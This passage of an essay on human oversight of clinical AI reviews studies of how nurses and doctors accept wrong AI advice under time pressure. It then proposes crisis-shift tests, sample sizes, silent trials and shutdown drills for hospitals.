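A fall can exceed 100% because the percentages measure changes in how well participants separated the two kinds of patient. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% decline closes it, so she can no longer tell the two kinds of patient apart. After a 120% decline, she worries slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

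The AI's notes did little to protect participants from its misleading predictions, even when the highlighted data didn't support them. Some of these predictions concerned routine cases that participants handled easily without help. This seriously weakens the usual argument that people and software will catch each other's mistakes because they make different ones.

The figures come from the two ends of the range, so an ordinary wrong prediction would presumably do less damage. Nearly all the participants were students, and in the mammogram study described earlier, experience gave radiologists some protection. The Ohio State researchers say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but their study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to settle this. The study also varied how correct the AI was but not how busy the participants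 were, so it shows that a misleading prediction can overwhelm a person's judgement when they aren't busy, but not how much worse the effect would be on a full ward.

### Emergency clinicians against the clock

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment on clinicians under time pressure. In it, 35 surgeons, emergency clinicians and critical-care clinicians from six US health systems worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children, deciding whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. A recorded briefing lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

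Each clinician worked without AI in three cases, with an AI summary of the findings in three, and with a summary plus recommendations in six. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician could receive were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Summaries alone made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98), but the experiment couldn't show that recommendations were better than summaries.

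Part of the apparent benefit probably came from something other than the recommendations. Clinicians saw them only when the briefing ended, but among answers settled before then, 64% were already correct in the recommendation condition, compared with 56% with no AI and 55% with summaries. Chance or a different mix of cases might explain that gap.

Wrong recommendations were on the screen for 71 decisions.

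| When the wrong recommendation appeared, the clinician | Decisions | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already chosen the right answer | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Had already chosen the wrong answer | 27 | 1 | 26 |
| Hadn't answered yet | 13 | 6 | 6 |

One clinician in the last row ran out of time. By a simple count, clinicians accepted wrong advice in 34 of 71 decisions (48%), but in 26 of those 34, the clinician had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Of the 31 answers that were right beforehand, clinicians changed only 2 to match the advice.

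The late arrival of the advice probably protected people, as it did in several of the time-pressure experiments. It also made the system less useful, because in about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. A hospital that showed recommendations earlier to make them more useful would also make wrong ones more dangerous, and would need to test the system again.

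Every condition had a countdown, so this experiment can't show what effect time pressure had. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. One surgical resident worried that a junior doctor might be afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency.

### Doctors who did catch unsafe advice

Results from a simulated intensive-care ward are more reassuring. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read its charts and prescribed two drugs, once before and once after seeing an AI's suggested doses. The suggestion was unsafe in 76 trials. The doctors said they would stop it in 83% of those trials, or 92% including trials in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

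However, the unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe suggestions, so some of their success came from a general reluctance to follow the AI. They were under no time pressure, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully reproduce the competing priorities of a real unit.

The increase from 83% to 92% depends on a senior doctor being free to answer. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials and senior doctors in 28%. During a surge, junior doctors would be the least likely to get the help they ask for. A test in which a senior doctor is always available would not show this.

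### What a crisis test should vary

A joint test for crisis use needs at least two versions of the same shift.

| | Ordinary shift | Crisis shift |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | 8 cases an hour | 24 cases an hour |
| Time | Staff can finish each case | The queue grows while they work |
| Staffing | Regular team, senior on call | Borrowed staff, nobody to ask |
| Cases | Familiar illnesses | Some that the software wasn't built for |
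| System | Usual rate of errors | More errors from halfway through, without warning |

The numbers are only examples. A dispatch centre could use numbers from the busiest hour of its last big storm. The time limit should apply to the whole session, not each case, as it would with a real queue.

The last row matters because staff may keep trusting a system after it becomes unreliable. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which the quality of an AI's chess advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the five after that. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop. A nurse might take much longer to adjust, because a patient's outcome may not be known for days.

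Liu also recommends measuring how well people do without the AI on the cases it gets wrong. The emergency-clinician study shows why. If a rushed team gets more of these cases wrong, the AI may have misled them, or they may have been unable to judge the cases anyway. To help tell which, testers can have a second group judge the same cases at the same pace without the AI.

Tests also need to measure how often people accept correct outputs, because a team that rejected everything would never accept wrong advice but would get no benefit from the software. In a study of judgements about art that Liu reanalysed, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

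### How many wrong outputs a test needs

The main practical obstacle is sample size. To compare two conditions, the number of wrong-advice trials needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

where p is the acceptance rate in the ordinary shift and q the rate in the crisis shift. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a rise from 7% to 12%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0025, or about 535.

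| Ordinary shift | Crisis shift | Wrong-advice trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12% | about 535 |
| 7% | 20% | about 105 |
| 17% | 22% | about 980 |
| 17% | 34% | about 100 |

The 7% starting rate matches the rate in the pathology experiment, where Rosbach and colleagues had only 280 assessments in each time condition, including both right and wrong AI estimates. Detecting the same five-point rise takes nearly twice as many trials if the starting rate is 17%, the share of unsafe doses that the intensive-care doctors didn't stop.

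These figures hold only if every trial is independent, but a nurse who trusts the software may accept many of its wrong outputs. A standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong outputs each person sees and r measures how alike one person's decisions are. If each nurse sees 20 wrong outputs and r is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The test then needs about 1,550 wrong-advice trials per condition, or 78 nurses. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, each nurse has to judge 200 cases to see 20 wrong outputs.

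Having the same nurses work both shifts would reduce the number of nurses needed, because each nurse's behavior in one shift could be compared with her behavior in the other. But a nurse who discovers in the ordinary shift that the software makes mistakes may be more careful in the crisis shift, so half the group should work the crisis shift first.

Two versions each of caseload, time, staffing and case familiarity make 16 combinations. The effect of each factor can be measured separately by spreading about 1,070 trials evenly across all 16, whereas running 535 trials in every combination would take 8,560. With the even spread, about 535 trials have a heavy caseload and 535 a light one, and the other three factors are split the same way. However, this design measures each factor's average effect, so it could easily miss harm that occurs only when overload and missing staff coincide, which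 is the combination a crisis is most likely to bring.

A single hospital would probably learn more by comparing an ordinary shift with one that combines all the pressures of a crisis than by testing each pressure separately. It couldn't tell which pressure caused any problems, but it would know whether its staff could still check the AI system's work.

A test before deployment may not need to detect a change as small as five points. If overloaded staff accept 30 of 60 wrong outputs, the true acceptance rate is probably between about 37% and 63%, ignoring differences between individuals. That is enough to conclude that human review won't make the system safe in a surge. However, a test this small can't rule out a moderate problem.

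### Replaying an old surge

Records of a past surge can give a test the real timing and mix of cases that a made-up one lacks. In the most detailed recent example, *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier simulation of New York's ventilator rules to eight ways of rationing, including a lottery, first come first served, and protocols from several US states and Canada.

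The data cover 2,365 adults on ventilators in the same New York City hospital system in spring 2020. For each day, the simulation uses records of who needed a ventilator, their SOFA scores, and when they came off the machine or died. Researchers read patients' charts to check for illnesses that some protocols count against a patient. They also filled short gaps in the ventilator records, which affected 2.2% of patient-days.

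The threshold for rationing and the number of runs are the same as in the earlier simulation. At 10 a.m. each day, the program ranks patients under the chosen protocol and assigns ventilators, except under first come first served, which follows the original times. If a ventilator becomes free at night, the program reassigns it at the next morning's ranking. The researchers again assumed that patients without a ventilator would die, but this time they also tested a milder assumption, in which patients who had survived in reality died in only 70% or 90% of runs. They plan to publish the outcomes separately.

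The simulation applies every rule exactly as the researchers coded it, but a real triage committee might refuse to take a ventilator from a patient who seemed to be improving, or decide that a score was out of date. The records can't show how often this would happen, because the hospitals weren't formally rationing.

Turning the protocols into code also removed some room for doctors' judgement. New York's rules let doctors exclude a patient for any unlisted condition that would cause death almost immediately. This clause was one of the few that relied on a doctor's own assessment, and the researchers marked it as impossible to implement in the simulation.

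A better forecast would combine the simulation with a joint test, in which real triage officers review the simulated patients' files at the pace of the original surge. The program could then include their refusals. If the rules withdrew 20 ventilators one morning and the committee refused five of the withdrawals, five waiting patients would not get a ventilator. The effect on deaths would depend on which five patients the committee protected, so the refusal rate alone wouldn't be enough to predict it.

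The same method would also work for other systems. An emergency-call centre could replay the calls from a past flood to its staff, in the original order and at the original speed, with the new software running alongside them.

### Silent trials and failure drills

In a silent trial, the software runs on live cases but staff don't see its outputs. This can expose faults that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The causes included a change in the patients' ages and a different image format. After the developers corrected these problems, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

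In a silent trial, an AI tool runs in the background and people don't see its output, so they can't rely on it too much. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* presents this as a safety advantage, and it is one, but it also means that a silent trial can't measure how much people would defer to the tool. Silent trials also vary a lot in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found huge differences in how researchers run them and no clear guidelines.

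Silent trials are useful for crisis planning mainly because they may already be running when a surge arrives, as Michigan's hidden deterioration scores were in 2020. The hospital then has an hour-by-hour record of what the software would have shown and can replay it to staff later. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends following the silent phase with tests of whether users are prone to automation bias or alert fatigue, then a limited pilot with human approval and a tested fallback.

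A tabletop exercise costs much less. Managers and staff talk through a scenario, such as a night when half the nurses are ill and the alerts have doubled. They might discover that the only person who can switch the software off doesn't work nights. But people tend to describe what they ought to do, so the exercise is a poor guide to how carefully they would check a score at 4 a.m.

To see how staff cope with a failure, an organisation needs a drill in which the system actually fails, using invented patients or a training copy of the software. A complete outage is the easiest failure to stage and to notice. The drill reveals more if the organisers freeze the data feed, so that the scores look normal but are two hours old, and time how long staff take to notice. The drill should continue after that, because staff may realise the scores are wrong and still struggle to rank patients without them.

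Simulation can also show that a system adds work. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* describes a simulation in which an AI led the treatment of a diabetic emergency. It concludes that AI should support clinicians in such cases, not lead them, until it is shown to reduce their mental burden. A team that finds a tool burdensome in a simulation may well abandon it in a disaster, and a test that measures only how often people accept wrong advice wouldn't predict that.

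### Do developers and regulators test for this?

The general frameworks don't require such tests. The Ohio State researchers criticise both the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for calling for human oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. The criticism of Article 14 is slightly unfair, because the article mentions automation bias. But a developer could comply by warning users about the bias, without measuring how often they accept a wrong output.

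Some evaluations do involve people. The evidence behind the FDA's emergency authorisation of CLEWICU included a study of how staff used the software. Developers of general-purpose models have run uplift trials, in which people attempt a dangerous task with and without the model. These trials are meant to show whether the model would make a malicious user more capable, so a participant who follows a wrong answer makes the model look safer. On a hospital ward, following a wrong answer could harm a patient.

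Companies and testing institutes may measure reliance under pressure without publishing the results. A hospital can ask the seller how often test users accepted wrong advice under a heavy caseload, how many wrong outputs that rate is based on, and who the users were. If the seller has only an AUC, the hospital will have to run the test itself or assume that human review will fail in a surge.

### Can anyone rehearse a crisis?

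One objection to these tests is that the next crisis won't resemble them. A trial of a sepsis alert designed in 2018 would not have simulated wards full of patients with a new virus and all planned operations cancelled. Simulated patients don't frighten staff, and no ethics committee would let researchers keep nurses on double shifts for two weeks to see when they stop checking the system's output. People can also start using a system for a different purpose. Testing a deterioration score as a warning to nurses would have shown little about using it to choose patients for a field hospital.

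But the pressures on staff are much easier to predict than their cause. Hospitals in 2020 had too many patients and borrowed clinicians, Facebook lost its reviewers, and New Orleans gets 20 calls about one car crash. Testers don't need to predict the virus to find out what happens when a nurse has three times her usual number of patients. Unfamiliar cases are harder to prepare, but testers can leave one known illness out of a model's training data and then include it in the test.

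The reply is convincing for overload and missing staff, but weaker for fear, exhaustion and new purposes. That makes a bad result more informative than a good one. If staff accept wrong advice twice as often after two hours of simulated overload, there is little reason to expect better after two weeks of real overload. If the rate doesn't rise, the staff may simply not have been tired or frightened enough. Nor should the rate in a simulation be treated as a forecast of the rate in a disaster. After the next surge, hospitals that had run such tests could compare the results with their logs to see whether the tests predict anything.

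The Ohio State researchers accept that no test before deployment can cover every situation. They also warn against simply patching each failure a test reveals, because other failures will remain. They think the tests should help people learn to notice and recover from mistakes nobody foresaw.

### What to settle beforehand

The most useful limit is on what a system's output may be used for. A hospital could let staff use a score to send a nurse to a patient sooner, but not as the sole reason to move anyone out of intensive care. If managers want to change this rule during a surge, a named person should have to approve the change and record why.

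Written limits may not be enough on their own. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* studied 87 nurses in Romania and found that 44 used the system as the procedure required. The share was 70% among nurses with training in AI rules and 36% among the rest. The trained nurses also had more confidence and support, so training may not explain the whole difference. Helping people judge their own performance doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In one of the experiments Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people's self-assessments more accurate but didn't detectably improve their answers when the AI was wrong.

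Hospitals can use the joint test to set a minimum staffing level. Suppose nurses accept wrong advice much more often once each handles more than 12 outputs an hour. A ward expecting 60 outputs an hour then needs at least five nurses. If only three come in, they can properly review 36 an hour, and the hospital needs a plan for the other 24. The software could withhold its low-risk labels, which staff on a full ward are most tempted to accept, and keep sending its most urgent alerts.

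Conditions for switching off an AI system should be measurable. They might include a shift below the staffing minimum, a data feed more than an hour old, or several missed test errors in a row. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that studies often call for rules on retiring clinical AI, but there is little evidence of how organisations do it.

Switching off an AI system needs its own test because people may not go back to working as they did before. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding those predictions brought accuracy only part of the way back to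 62%. When the screen displayed a message that the model "defers to you", clinicians more often failed to treat a condition the patient had.

The study's participants may have taken the AI's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. The system still showed some of its predictions, so a complete shutdown might have a different effect. A hospital could test this in a drill by varying the wording of the shutdown notice and counting how many patients go untreated after each version.
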